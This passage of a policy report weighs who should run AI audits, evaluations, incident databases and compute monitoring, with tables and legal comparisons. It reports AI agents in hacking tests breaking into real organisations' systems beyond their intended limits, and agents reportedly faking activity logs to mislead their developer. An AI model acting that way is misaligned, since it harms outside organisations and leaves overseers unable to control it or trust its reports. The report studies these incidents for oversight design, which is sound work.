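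A compromise would be for an oversight body to register any evaluator with basic qualifications, inspect its work, and remove it if the work is poor. The PCAOB does something similar for auditors of American listed companies. To limit political control, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that several governments appoint the oversight body's board and that many of its members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Registration would keep entry fairly open, but would protect the public only if the inspectors had enough money and access to repeat some of the audits.

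The table compares the four designs as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Professional audits | Licensed IVOs | Compulsory insurance | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the auditor? | Non-profit body, under standards the government approves | State or federal government | Nobody, but the government licenses the insurer | Nobody |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer, except at the highest level | Developer, from a licensed list | Insurer | Developer |
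| Who pays? | Developer at AAL-1 and AAL-2, somebody else above that | Developer | Insurer, from the developer's premiums | Developer |
| What does a failed audit trigger? | Recommended fixes and a report to the board | No certificate, so no legal or commercial benefits | Higher premiums, required changes or no insurance | A report to a board committee |
| Main objection | Too few qualified auditors | Developers can shop for a lenient IVO | Losses could be too large to insure | No clear penalty for breaking a promise |
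| Best reply | Train academics and combine specialist firms | Revoke licences, assign IVOs and register every attempt | Shared industry fund, with government help above a limit | Government can apply pressure in other ways and may legislate later |
| Status | Early trials at AAL-1 | Pilot law in Connecticut, bills elsewhere | Proposal | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

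## Which AI evaluations should be public, private or shared?

AI evaluation covers several different tasks, though plans for private auditors often treat it as a single job. Checking whether a company follows its own safety policy requires different experts, access and levels of secrecy from checking whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, so the best provider may differ too. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for guidance in industries that have been inspecting risky products for decades.

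### What nine other regimes do

They compared eight American inspection systems with the EU's system for large online platforms. They rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including how uncertain its risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how hard it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. They then noted whether a public body helps develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it.

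| What the auditors check | Average rating | What the public body does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three steps |
| Aircraft | 2.4 | All three steps |
| Medical software | 2.3 | All three steps |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 | All three steps |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Develops the rules |
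| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | Develops the rules |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Develops the rules |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Develops the rules |

Governments are clearly more involved where the ratings are higher. But advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.9, depending on how dangerous one thinks it is, and that range covers most of the table. A government therefore can't use the comparison to decide how to treat AI until it has judged how dangerous AI is.

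The pattern also describes what governments do, not what works, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Aircraft are near the top of the table, yet the FAA had delegated most of the approval tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Credit ratings are near the bottom, partly because the study based its assessment of the possible harm to outsiders on a British government estimate for a technical failure at a large bank. That assessment looks far too low after the 2008 financial crisis.

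### Three steps and three levels of access

Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into a procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are serious or poorly understood, the claims are hard to verify or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or somebody a public body appoints.
2. Ask who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of similar audits favours private firms, which can expand faster.
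3. Choose the type of auditor that fits. The options are a public body, a private auditor that a public body appoints, a private auditor that the developer selects, and the developer's own staff.

Whether an AI model's evaluation should be public, private or shared depends heavily on how much of the model the auditor needs to see. With black-box access, auditors can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. With white-box access, they can study its internal workings, including its weights. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model gives each possible next word. Some audits also need information from outside the model, such as company documents or records of how people use it.

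The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks, such as threats to national security, when those tests need grey- or white-box access or sensitive information. It recommends that private auditors, under public oversight, handle audits of a company's governance, most audits of its security, and simpler black-box tests. Those audits are more standardised, and competition could encourage better methods.

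This is a sensible starting point, but the evaluator's level of access to the model is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a test is to run. A black-box test of an agent with internet access, like the one that went wrong at UK AISI in July 2026, can be riskier to run than a white-box study of a model on an isolated computer.

### How many public testers would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public auditors. In one method, they took the number of public inspectors per dollar of revenue in other industries and applied it to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion. That industry would need 100 to 200 inspectors at the rate for medical devices and 600 to 900 at the rate for aviation.

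Revenue is a poor measure of how much work inspectors would have. If the industry grew to $100 billion with the same number of developers and models, this method would give four times as many inspectors for much the same work. Stein and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a rough first estimate.

They also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much labour each kind of audit would take. The most demanding tests included experts attacking a model, attempts to draw out its hidden abilities, studies of how people use it, and assessments of its effects on society. If the risks proved serious, each of these four could soon take 10 to 100 people working for a month on one model. Judging all the evidence could take another 3 to 20. A public body that did all this for one new model every month would therefore need 43 to 420 people.

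UK AISI, with about 100 technical staff, is in the lower part of that range. So is the EU AI Office, whose compliance and safety units have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 110, well short of the 160 that the Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommends by 2030. CAISSI is probably below the range altogether. If each tester cost $300,000 a year including overheads, its $10 million would pay for 33 people, with nothing left for computing power.

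The estimate of hundreds of staff is plausible for a regulator that has to examine every leading model thoroughly. UK AISI has produced valuable results with a smaller team, but it chooses what to test and doesn't have to audit companies' procedures.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for UK AISI, almost twice its current annual budget. In the United States, ABC News reports that even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But funding doesn't guarantee key staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office at one point had more than 125 employees but still no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

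### Who should write the tests?

One group can develop a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four ways to develop a test. Merlin Stein contributed to both this report and the 2024 paper, so the agreement between them is not independent support.

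| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Secure, independent, can use classified information | Expensive, does little to build up other evaluators |
| Government institute with hired experts | Adds specialist knowledge while keeping oversight | Expensive, takes time to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | More experiments, more chances to repeat results | Less quality control and public accountability |
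| AI developer | Expert and cheap | Conflict of interest, less outside control |

The report's main discussion has eight numbered criteria for deciding whether an evaluation should be public, private or shared, although its summary refers to nine. Four concern the risk: how much specialist knowledge the test needs, whether it involves classified information, how urgent it is, and how important it is to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the test's makers need, how much the test costs to develop, what technical skills it takes, and how easily others could verify that it works.

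Thurnherr and colleagues would first use these criteria to identify who can develop the test, then choose among those candidates by asking who would be fastest and who is independent enough. A conflict of interest matters less if outsiders can check the work. For example, a developer might reasonably write a test for its own models if a public body could quickly tell when the test was too easy.

Who should run an evaluation can depend as much on the method as on the subject. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should themselves test whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the test needs deep access and possibly classified information. For tests of whether a model makes published knowledge easier to use, they recommend paying several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring developers to write tests that others can verify.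 They recommend the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse.

They also worry about relying on one government institute, which could lose its funding. One of their suggestions is that the institute negotiate model access for outside groups, so that those groups depend less on contracts with developers. Free software also helps, and in June 2026 AISI announced that it was releasing more of its evaluation software, in addition to Inspect.

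### Government laboratories that contractors run

Debates about PFI often leave out a nearly opposite arrangement, in which the government owns a laboratory and a contractor runs it. The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. These 16 are among about 40 federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which do long-term work for a government agency. Some other FFRDCs, such as those run by the RAND Corporation, use the contractor's own buildings.

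When a contractor runs a government-owned laboratory, the government keeps the residual control rights. It can replace the contractor without losing the equipment, and most of the staff usually transfer to the new one. The government covers approved costs and adds a fee, part of which often depends on an annual review. The contractor therefore can't simply keep whatever it saves by lowering quality, as the prison contractor in Hart's model could, but it also has less reason to save money.

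An FFRDC can see confidential government and company data that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, federal rules require it to be free from conflicts of interest and bar it from using its position to compete with private companies for ordinary federal contracts. Its agreement lasts up to five years, and before renewing it, the agency must review the centre's performance and whether the centre is still needed.

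The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that runs an FFRDC for the US Space Force, is a good example because it checks other companies' work. Its engineers verify that rockets carrying military satellites are ready to launch, and it makes no rockets itself. The Air Force, which ran these launches at the time, cut back on such checks in the 1990s. Three Titan IV missions in a row then failed between August 1998 and April 1999. After an official review called for stronger independent checks, the Air Force restored them and went more than a decade without losing another major satellite in a launch failure. Newer rockets probably helped too.

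Los Alamos National Laboratory had a much worse experience. In 2014, a drum of nuclear waste that its contractor had packed with an unsuitable cat litter burst in an underground store in New Mexico, which then closed for almost three years. The government cut the contractor's fee for that year by about 90% and later chose a new one, which took over in 2018. But the government could punish the contractor only after the accident. Regular competition for the contract also did not bring in a completely new team, because the University of California, which had run Los Alamos since 1943, was a partner in both the old contractor and the new one.

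The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes something similar for AI. It argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the Commerce Department needs, and that the department should sponsor a new FFRDC. The laboratory would look for security risks in AI but also promote American AI products abroad, which would recreate CAISI's conflict of interest in a new organisation. FFRDC rules protect a laboratory's judgement from companies, but they do much less to protect it from its sponsor.

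Britain is trying a looser mix of public and private support. HM Treasury's October announcement also includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This may be a good deal for a laboratory that uses AI to track diseases, but it would be a bad one if the laboratory had to judge those companies' models, because it would depend on them for much of its computing budget.

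### Four evaluations compared

Who should provide an evaluation depends mainly on how well a contract can specify good work, how secret the material is, how much harm a missed danger could do and how many organisations can do the job. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Biological-weapons test | Cyber-capability test | Audit of safety procedures | Routine public benchmark |
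|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a contract specify good work? | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Almost entirely |
| How secret is the material? | Some is classified | Test answers and new software flaws are sensitive | Commercially confidential | Public, except for withheld answers |
| How harmful is a missed danger? | Possibly catastrophic, and it may stay hidden | Very, but attacks often reveal it sooner | Potentially very, but indirectly | Usually not very, because others can repeat the test |
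| How many competent providers exist? | Very few | Some | Many for procedures, few who also know AI | Many |
| Best provider | Mainly public | Shared | Private, under public inspection | Private or non-profit, with public money |

A biological-weapons test might begin with questions about laboratory methods, but a good score doesn't show that the model would help a real attacker. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes benchmarks like this from tests that measure how access to a model changes what people can do. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give one group an AI model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups complete a harmless laboratory task.

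Universities and non-profits could run uplift studies for the government, because a contract can specify much of the work, such as the number of participants. If 10% of people succeed without the model, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, using the usual statistical standard. NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies could eventually make such requirements easier to write. But a contract can't specify which harmless task best represents work on a weapon, and the people who choose it may need classified information. Government experts should make that choice, run the most sensitive tests themselves and judge the combined evidence.

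Cyber tests suit a more even split between government and contractors. A contractor can build a simulated network, and it is usually obvious whether a model has broken in. There are also more specialist companies to choose from. Zero Energy was defeated the first time it was used, which suggests that governments need several teams building new networks at once. That would be difficult for one public laboratory. The government should still keep some networks secret, run its own tests on the most capable models and repeat a sample of the contractors' tests.

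An audit of safety procedures checks whether a developer follows its own policies. Auditors can compare the policies with records, interview staff and recheck the same evidence later. Accounting and certification firms already know how to do this, although they would need AI specialists to recognise a weak policy. Private auditors are a reasonable choice if the developer does not choose them and public inspectors repeat some of their work. Even a clean report would provide little evidence about dangers that the procedures were not designed to catch.

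A routine public benchmark needs the least government involvement. Anyone can run the same questions on a model and compare the results, so a careless or biased benchmark maker should be easy to expose. The benchmark is still a public good, which justifies public grants. Its makers should withhold some questions to detect models that were trained on the answers. If a benchmark covers dangerous knowledge, as some biology and chemistry benchmarks do, its makers also need to consider whether publishing it would help an attacker.

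### Where the advice has aged

Stein and colleagues expected that public bodies could handle the volume of audits because there are few frontier developers. But OpenAI alone released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months in the second half of 2026. An uplift study that needs hundreds of volunteers may not finish before the model it tests has a successor. Evaluators could run quick tests on every release and save uplift studies for models whose scores have jumped.

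Their staffing estimate also assumes that people run the tests, but AI agents can now do much of that work. In the earlier example of one model a month, running the tests took 40 to 400 people and judging the evidence took 3 to 20. If agents did nine-tenths of the running but none of the judging, the total would fall from 43–420 people to 7–60. The saving could be smaller, because agents make it easier to run more tests, which produce more records for people to check.

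Using agents also creates a conflict of interest that neither the 2024 paper nor the Oxford report discusses. A public evaluator is not fully independent of a developer if it uses one of the developer's models to grade another, even if it takes no money from the company. It could instead grade with a rival's model, or with an open-weight model run on its own computers. It should also test the grader by planting faults for it to find, as it would test a human evaluator.

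Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, public bodies learned by doing audits themselves, helped to standardise the methods and then handed more of the work to private firms. For the most dangerous AI risks, that handover still looks premature because nobody has yet written a standard for private firms to follow. UK AISI said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

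## Who should run AI incident databases?

Evaluators mostly test for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Incident reports are one of the main ways to learn about other dangers, including accidents during the tests. Handling incidents involves three jobs, more than one website could do: collecting public reports, receiving confidential reports from developers, and investigating causes.

Anyone can compile an incident database from newspapers and court filings without legal power. Its editors mainly need researchers to trust that they classify events consistently. A body that receives confidential reports has to get companies to hand over facts that nobody else has, and keep some of them secret, because an account of how a model broke into a company could help somebody do it again.

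An investigator needs the most power. It has to secure records before anyone deletes them, question employees, and stay independent of both the developer and the regulator, whose own rules may have contributed to the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this job in American aviation, but AI has no such body. The NTSB can issue subpoenas but can't fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s.

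### What the public databases miss

The OECD, which is funded by its member governments, also runs an incident monitor. The monitor's software searches news from around the world and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. It can cover more news than human editors, but it is more likely to split one event into two or mistake a commentary for a new incident. Like the non-profit AI Incident Database, it will rarely include an accident that a company has kept secret.

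There seems to be no good estimate of how many AI incidents these databases miss. In medicine, where doctors have had official reporting systems for decades, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of harmful drug reactions and found that a median of 94% went unreported.

Researchers could roughly estimate the total number of AI incidents by comparing two databases. Suppose one contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 500, and the two databases together cover 290 of them. But databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. An overlap of 100 would reduce it to 300, even if hundreds of incidents never reached the press. Duplicates can cause the opposite error, because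 researchers may miss a match when the same event is filed under two descriptions.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to make frontier developers report incidents to a government. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer must report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES):

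1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

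New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose similar duties. The EU deadlines in the table come from the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force for the most capable general-purpose models |
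| What triggers a report | The four kinds of incident above | Critical safety incidents, under a law largely aligned with California's | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cyber breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cyber breach |
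| Who receives it | Cal OES, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual report | No routine publication of individual reports |

New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the last amendments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules, so it may be able to clarify the duty without a new law. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026),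 a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. In August, a Cal OES official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It had not killed or injured anyone or done $1 billion of damage. The law didn't cover Anthropic's and Meta's incidents that summer either. This was partly deliberate, as legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to cases of actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

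The official's answer may not settle the Hugging Face case. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had not clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. The dispute shows how much discretion a company has, because it must judge whether its own incident qualifies before anyone else knows about it.

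OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but only the legislature can change the law's definition of an incident.

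Congress has not required AI developers to report incidents. A 2022 law on cyberattacks will eventually require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks on their systems, which might include attacks by an AI agent. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, four years later, the government still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident.

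### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to land. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

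The FAA, the aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to use it, because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences for the mistakes they described. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA knew a great deal about aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, and the FAA still pays for it. It works as follows:

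1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what went wrong.
2. Analysts, most of whom work for a contractor, read the report and may phone the person for more details.
3. If there is an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without saying who reported it.
4. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date, and removes other identifying details.
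5. Analysts add selected reports to a public database.

A pilot with the stamped slip also normally avoids a fine or suspension if the FAA learns about the mistake from another source, though the FAA can still record a violation. To qualify, the pilot must have sent the report within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities.

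NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year. These can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify each account. They are much more useful for finding problems, such as a confusing chart that several crews have misread.

Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. A report about an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills might identify its developer even with every name removed. Pilots report their own mistakes, whereas a company's report goes through managers and lawyers who may want to leave things out.

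An AI incident database should therefore accept reports from individual employees as well as from companies. California partly does this. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services, offers a confidential portal open to companies and the public, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, even though contractors build and run many of the tests in which models have escaped.

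### How the CVE catalogue nearly lost its funding

A reporting system also needs reliable funding, as the near-collapse of the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue showed. Since 1999, CVE has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a software company, a security firm and a hospital can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, runs the catalogue, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. Hundreds of other organisations, including Microsoft and Google, can also assign numbers under common rules.

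On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the board in a letter, which was leaked, that the catalogue's funding would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. If it hadn't, new flaws might have gone without numbers, or several organisations might have started numbering them in incompatible ways.

Some of the catalogue's board members responded by announcing a non-profit CVE Foundation, which would reduce the catalogue's dependence on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May 2025. CISA argued that the catalogue should stay in public hands, but said it would consider more varied funding. The programme survived the end of the extension in March 2026, but still relies mainly on one agency and one contractor. Users now have more alternatives if the money runs out again, though the additional organisations may duplicate work.

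Putting a government agency in charge would not have removed the risk. NIST, a public agency, runs its own database, where it adds severity ratings and other details to CVE records. In early 2024 it cut back this work, and thousands of flaws accumulated without analysis.

An AI incident system could copy CVE's common numbering, which would make it much easier to find duplicates and compare databases. It should also have several funders from the start, on multi-year agreements that end on different dates.

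### Who knew about Anthropic's incidents?

Anthropic's disclosures between July and September 2026 show how information about an AI accident spreads without a reporting system. In each incident, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September assessment give most of these dates.

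| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Apparently nobody |
| From April | Three other models did the same in separate tests | Apparently nobody, although a public software library automatically removed a malicious package that one of them had uploaded |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | The public, but not whose agent it was |
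| 21 July | OpenAI said its own models were responsible | The public, including Anthropic |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sent out warnings | Its testing partner, Irregular, and two of the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its findings | The public |
| August | Anthropic found the January incident while gathering records for METR | Anthropic, and later the affected parties |
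| September | Anthropic published the January incident and a new explanation | The public |

Once Anthropic started looking for incidents, it moved quickly, publishing six days after it found the first three, well within California's 15-day deadline. The two affected organisations it had contacted by then had not noticed the break-ins, so no journalist could have learned about them from those organisations. In its July account, Anthropic did not mention telling any government.

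Mandatory reporting alone would not have revealed the incidents sooner, because every deadline starts when a company discovers a problem. A company that never checks its records has nothing to report. Reporting laws therefore need a companion rule requiring developers to monitor risky tests and search the records afterwards. Even a serious search can miss something, as Anthropic's first one did. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

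A confidential system might have helped much more by passing on a warning from another company. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents the next day. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If OpenAI had reported that to a central body, which had then alerted other developers by 1 June, Anthropic would have found its own incidents about seven weeks earlier, assuming it reacted as quickly as it did in July. United's near miss exposed the same gap in 1974, when one airline had a warning that another needed.

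The central body could also have looked for links between incidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved exercises from the same partner, which had also worked with the UK AI Security Institute. With reports from all of these organisations, the central body could have asked each of the partner's customers to check its connections. It's less clear that a warning would have prevented the institute's accident, since OpenAI's announcement had been public for a week when staff discovered the accident, and the agents were meant to have internet access.

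But confidentiality could have made things worse if the central body had filed OpenAI's report without alerting anyone, so the alerts matter at least as much as the reports. California's public records law doesn't apply to SB 53 reports, and the annual summary will be anonymous. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, and Cal OES had told nobody, Anthropic might not have searched.

The first explanation of an accident may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a flaw in what the models were inclined to do. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning the models with altered evidence. It concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task and had pursued the task recklessly. An official database that recorded the July explanation and never updated it would list the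 wrong cause. The EU's code of practice reduces this risk by requiring updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, whereas SB 53 allows but does not require developers to amend their reports.

Independent investigators might have questioned the July explanation sooner. Anthropic has now agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks and to let its employees share confidential information. OpenAI let its investigators examine only 18 days of activity, from late June to mid-July, and had them agree not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Both companies chose the terms of their own investigations, which the NTSB would not let an airline do.

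### Who should do each job?

Companies have the facts about incidents, but reporting them can cost customers and invite lawsuits. Suppose a developer discovers a break-in that nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost $5 million in claims and lost business. If the developer keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the truth will come out, which would cost $20 million. The expected cost of silence is $2 million, so a company that cared only about money would not report the break-in.

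SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Adding that fine for failing to report raises the expected cost of silence to only $2.1 million, and the fine would have to be more than $30 million to change the developer's decision. Protecting developers that report promptly could work instead. If they avoided most penalties, so that reporting cost them $1 million, they would be better off reporting even without a fine. Companies do care about other things, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published more than California required, but a system shouldn't depend on every developer doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework from Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents.

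A government can require reports and offer that protection. But it might use the reports to punish the companies that file them, or withhold them because they embarrass an industry it wants to promote. The American testing centre has stopped publishing its reports on particular models, so the risk of withholding is more than theoretical. Non-profits are more open, but they can't require reports or offer the same protection, and their donors can lose interest.

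Confidential reports should go to a public body that neither regulates AI companies nor promotes them, just as pilots can send confidential reports to NASA. California partly follows this model by sending reports to an emergency office. But that office can pass them to other state agencies, and SB 53 doesn't offer protection from penalties in return for a prompt report. A contractor could do the daily work, as one does for NASA, provided the government owned the data. Reporting should be compulsory for serious harm and for any break-in to an outside system, even if the damage is small. Reporting of lesser near misses could be voluntary, with protection for honest mistakes but not for crimes or deliberate concealment. Victims should keep their right to sue.

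The law should also set deadlines for the body that receives the reports. The body could have two or three days to alert other developers and testers, and perhaps 90 days to publish an account of what happened. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, suggests dividing the information by what each group needs. The public would learn whether the developer had suspended access to the model and who was investigating. Officials and independent evaluators would get much more. Details of how to repeat an attack would go only to people working on a fix.

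A non-profit should keep collecting the public reports, with grants from several governments as well as donors. Outsiders could then check the official records against the non-profit's. If newspapers reported 20 serious incidents in a year and the confidential system had received only five of them, either companies were ignoring the law or the definition of a serious incident was too narrow.

Investigations need a separate public body with legal powers like the NTSB's. It should not belong to a government testing laboratory, because such laboratories have accidents too. It could keep a small permanent staff and bring in specialists from groups such as METR, which would have much better access under its powers than they can negotiate themselves. It would also need the right to publish its findings without approval from the developer or a minister.

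## Who should monitor the computing power used for AI?

Records of computing power can give a much earlier warning than incident reports, which come after something has gone wrong. To train a very large model, a company has to buy or rent thousands of chips, find enough electricity and run the machines for weeks. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers already record this activity for business purposes. A government could require these companies to monitor their customers and report to it, collect the information itself, or join other governments in setting up an international monitoring body.

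### What each record shows

Laws usually measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the revoked US order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. The table shows how long different numbers of Nvidia H100s, AI chips from 2022, would take to reach each threshold if they ran at 40% of their theoretical top speed, which is plausible for a large training run.

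| Number of H100 chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | About a year | About 10½ years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Anyone who knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, can work out the most training the customer could have done, without seeing the model or its data. But the same chips can be used to answer users' questions, so heavy use doesn't prove that anyone trained a model.

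| Record | Who holds it | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and dealers | How many chips a buyer could have | Resale, smuggling and what the chips do |
| Cloud accounts | Cloud companies | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | The owner behind a front company, and chips rented elsewhere |
| Data-centre power and location | Operators, electricity suppliers, planning offices | The size of a site | Who uses it and for what |
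| Functions built into chips | Chip makers, or whoever receives the signals | A chip's location, and possibly whether it is busy | Who is using the chip, and older chips without the function |

A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company, but the chips themselves are easier to hide. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers got more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s, a company that had all of them could reach 10^26 operations in about three months.

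Sales records also may not show the real buyer if a front company makes the purchase. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which stops a nearby decoy from answering for it. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy.

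Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the water. Location verification also does not show who is using the chip, and the user could be a customer in another country.

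On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. This is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. The company also checks some customers' sites after delivery.

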